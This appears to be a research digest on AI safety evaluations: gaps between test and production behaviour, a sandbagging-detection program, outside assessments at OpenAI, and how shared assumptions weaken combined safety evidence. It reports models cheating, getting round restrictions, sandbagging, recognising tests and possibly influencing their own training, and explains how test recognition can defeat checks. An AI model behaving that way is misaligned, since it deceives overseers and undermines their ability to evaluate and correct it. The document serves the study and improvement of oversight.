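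*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' success rates in safety tests and on similar decisions in production. The decisions arose in long agent tasks, when a model met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

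The gap probably arose because the models often misread what the tests were for. It was largest for models that most often stated the wrong objective in their reasoning. To give a hypothetical example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might try to get round a restriction it would otherwise respect. Telling models only that they were being tested did not change their performance significantly. Telling them the correct objective raised it substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it substantially.

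A small experiment by peralice shows how much a hint about the objective can matter. peralice tested models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may be compatible with the OpenAI study, because the line announced a test and also hinted at what it measured.

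These results mean that developers can't correct test scores by a fixed amount, because recognising a test can make a model's score too high or too low, depending on the model and on what it infers the test is about. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and production directly, which is a better approach when somebody can grade the production decisions. On tasks that nobody can grade, developers can measure only whether visible behaviour differs between the two settings.

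### Models that answer questions about other models

Developers currently need a new test for each question they want to ask about a model. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the nonprofit research lab Transluce to train a general assistant for this work. A person would ask in ordinary language, for instance, whether a model hides an objective or treats users differently after guessing who they are. The assistant would turn the question into a program that tests the model, and find cases that a person can check by running the program.

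One of Steinhardt's examples is a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The program works as follows:

1. A language model writes 20 tasks of a given kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. The model under study does each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without it.
3. A judge model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
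4. The program reports sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

The assistant would learn to predict some of a program's outputs from others. It could then infer which kinds of task are likely to produce a gap of more than 1.5 points. Transluce plans to train it first on a very large number of experiments on the model under study, then by reinforcement learning on questions with verified answers, and finally on conversations.

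This plan is attractive because nobody has to label the training data. Running a program gives the true value of its outputs, so Steinhardt argues that the data can never be "wrong". But the data are correct only about what the program measures, and a developer still has to decide whether that is the intended behaviour. If a model recognises that the unlabelled tasks are also tests, it may do equally badly on both versions, and the program will detect no sandbagging. A weak judge might also miss a drop in quality. A training proxy has the same problem.

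Searching many kinds of task also produces false alarms. If the ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2, a gap of more than 1.5 points will appear by chance about 0.9% of the time, so a search of 1,000 kinds of task would turn up around nine false cases. Repeating the test on new tasks would eliminate nearly all of them, which is a good reason to let people rerun the program. Transluce's plan divides the work into stages so that the lab can tell early whether it is on track.

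### Outside assessments

Developers who build their own evaluations may overlook faults in their methods or have an interest in favourable results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's part in the pilot, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The review begins in early December 2026. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited chains of thought. They can also examine selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training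 and testing, and OpenAI's safety case documents, which set out the company's arguments that a model is safe.

The reviewers will have some independence. Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment for the review, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and the requests OpenAI refused. However, OpenAI approves the reviewers, decides whether to grant further access and can ask for non-public information to be removed. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

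A favourable report from outside reviewers would be good evidence that OpenAI's evaluations are well designed for the faults they target. It would give the public less evidence about the newest models, because these are often internal. Outside reviewers also have no known correct answers for tasks that nobody can evaluate, and a model may recognise their tests as easily as the company's. The reviewers are most useful for finding errors that another competent person could see but that the company has missed or has no incentive to report.

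### Combining evidence that may share a mistake

A developer will probably have to base a decision on many imperfect checks. If the checks are independent, combining even weak ones quickly lowers the chance of missing a serious flaw. For example, if each of ten checks has a 30% chance of missing the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

Now suppose that all the checks rest on one assumption, such as that the model can't tell when it is being tested, and that there is a 5% chance the assumption is false. If it is false, every check misses the flaw. The chance that the flaw survives n checks is then

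0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ.

| Number of checks | Independent checks | Checks with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

With the shared assumption, going from five checks to ten reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. Reducing the chance that the assumption is false from 5% to 1% would lower the risk far more, to 1.2% with five checks.

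Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI system produces ten papers that each suggest its successor is not scheming. If all ten assume that the successor's behaviour is best understood as that of a character it has learned to play, that shared assumption may make them all wrong. Each paper could be correct given the assumption, so a reviewer who examined them one at a time would find no error.

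They identify three sources of such links. The AI systems doing the research may share weights, training data or a flawed reward model. Human reviewers may share biases. The research may depend on common methods and ideas. Using another company's model does not address shared human biases or shared methods.

Comparing checks in pairs can miss some dependencies between them. Suppose that checks A and B each miss a flaw half the time, independently of each other. Check C misses it whenever A and B give the same result and catches it whenever they differ. Any two of the three checks are then independent, but the chance that all three miss the flaw is one in four, because C always misses it when A and B both do. If all three checks were independent together, the chance would be one in eight.

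The link between a signal and the intended behaviour can also change from one model to the next. If a new model learns to influence how training changes it, every result that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable for that model, even if it was sound for the previous one.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing tools from fields that already combine linked judgements. One is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each claim depends on other claims. To build one, developers must state the links they know about, but the diagram can't include links they have missed. Relying on a few important papers would also make the links simpler, though if an AI system chose the papers, developers would have to trust its choice.

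Another proposal is for an AI agent to produce a small set of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Developers would score the set by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from it. People could then examine a few studies closely instead of skimming hundreds. But if the original research shared a false assumption, the new studies could score well by reproducing the original conclusions, so people would still need to test the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues also want to test how well AI agents predict sets of linked events. Since the outcomes would eventually be known, this would show whether an agent allows for shared errors before anyone uses it to combine evidence about safety.
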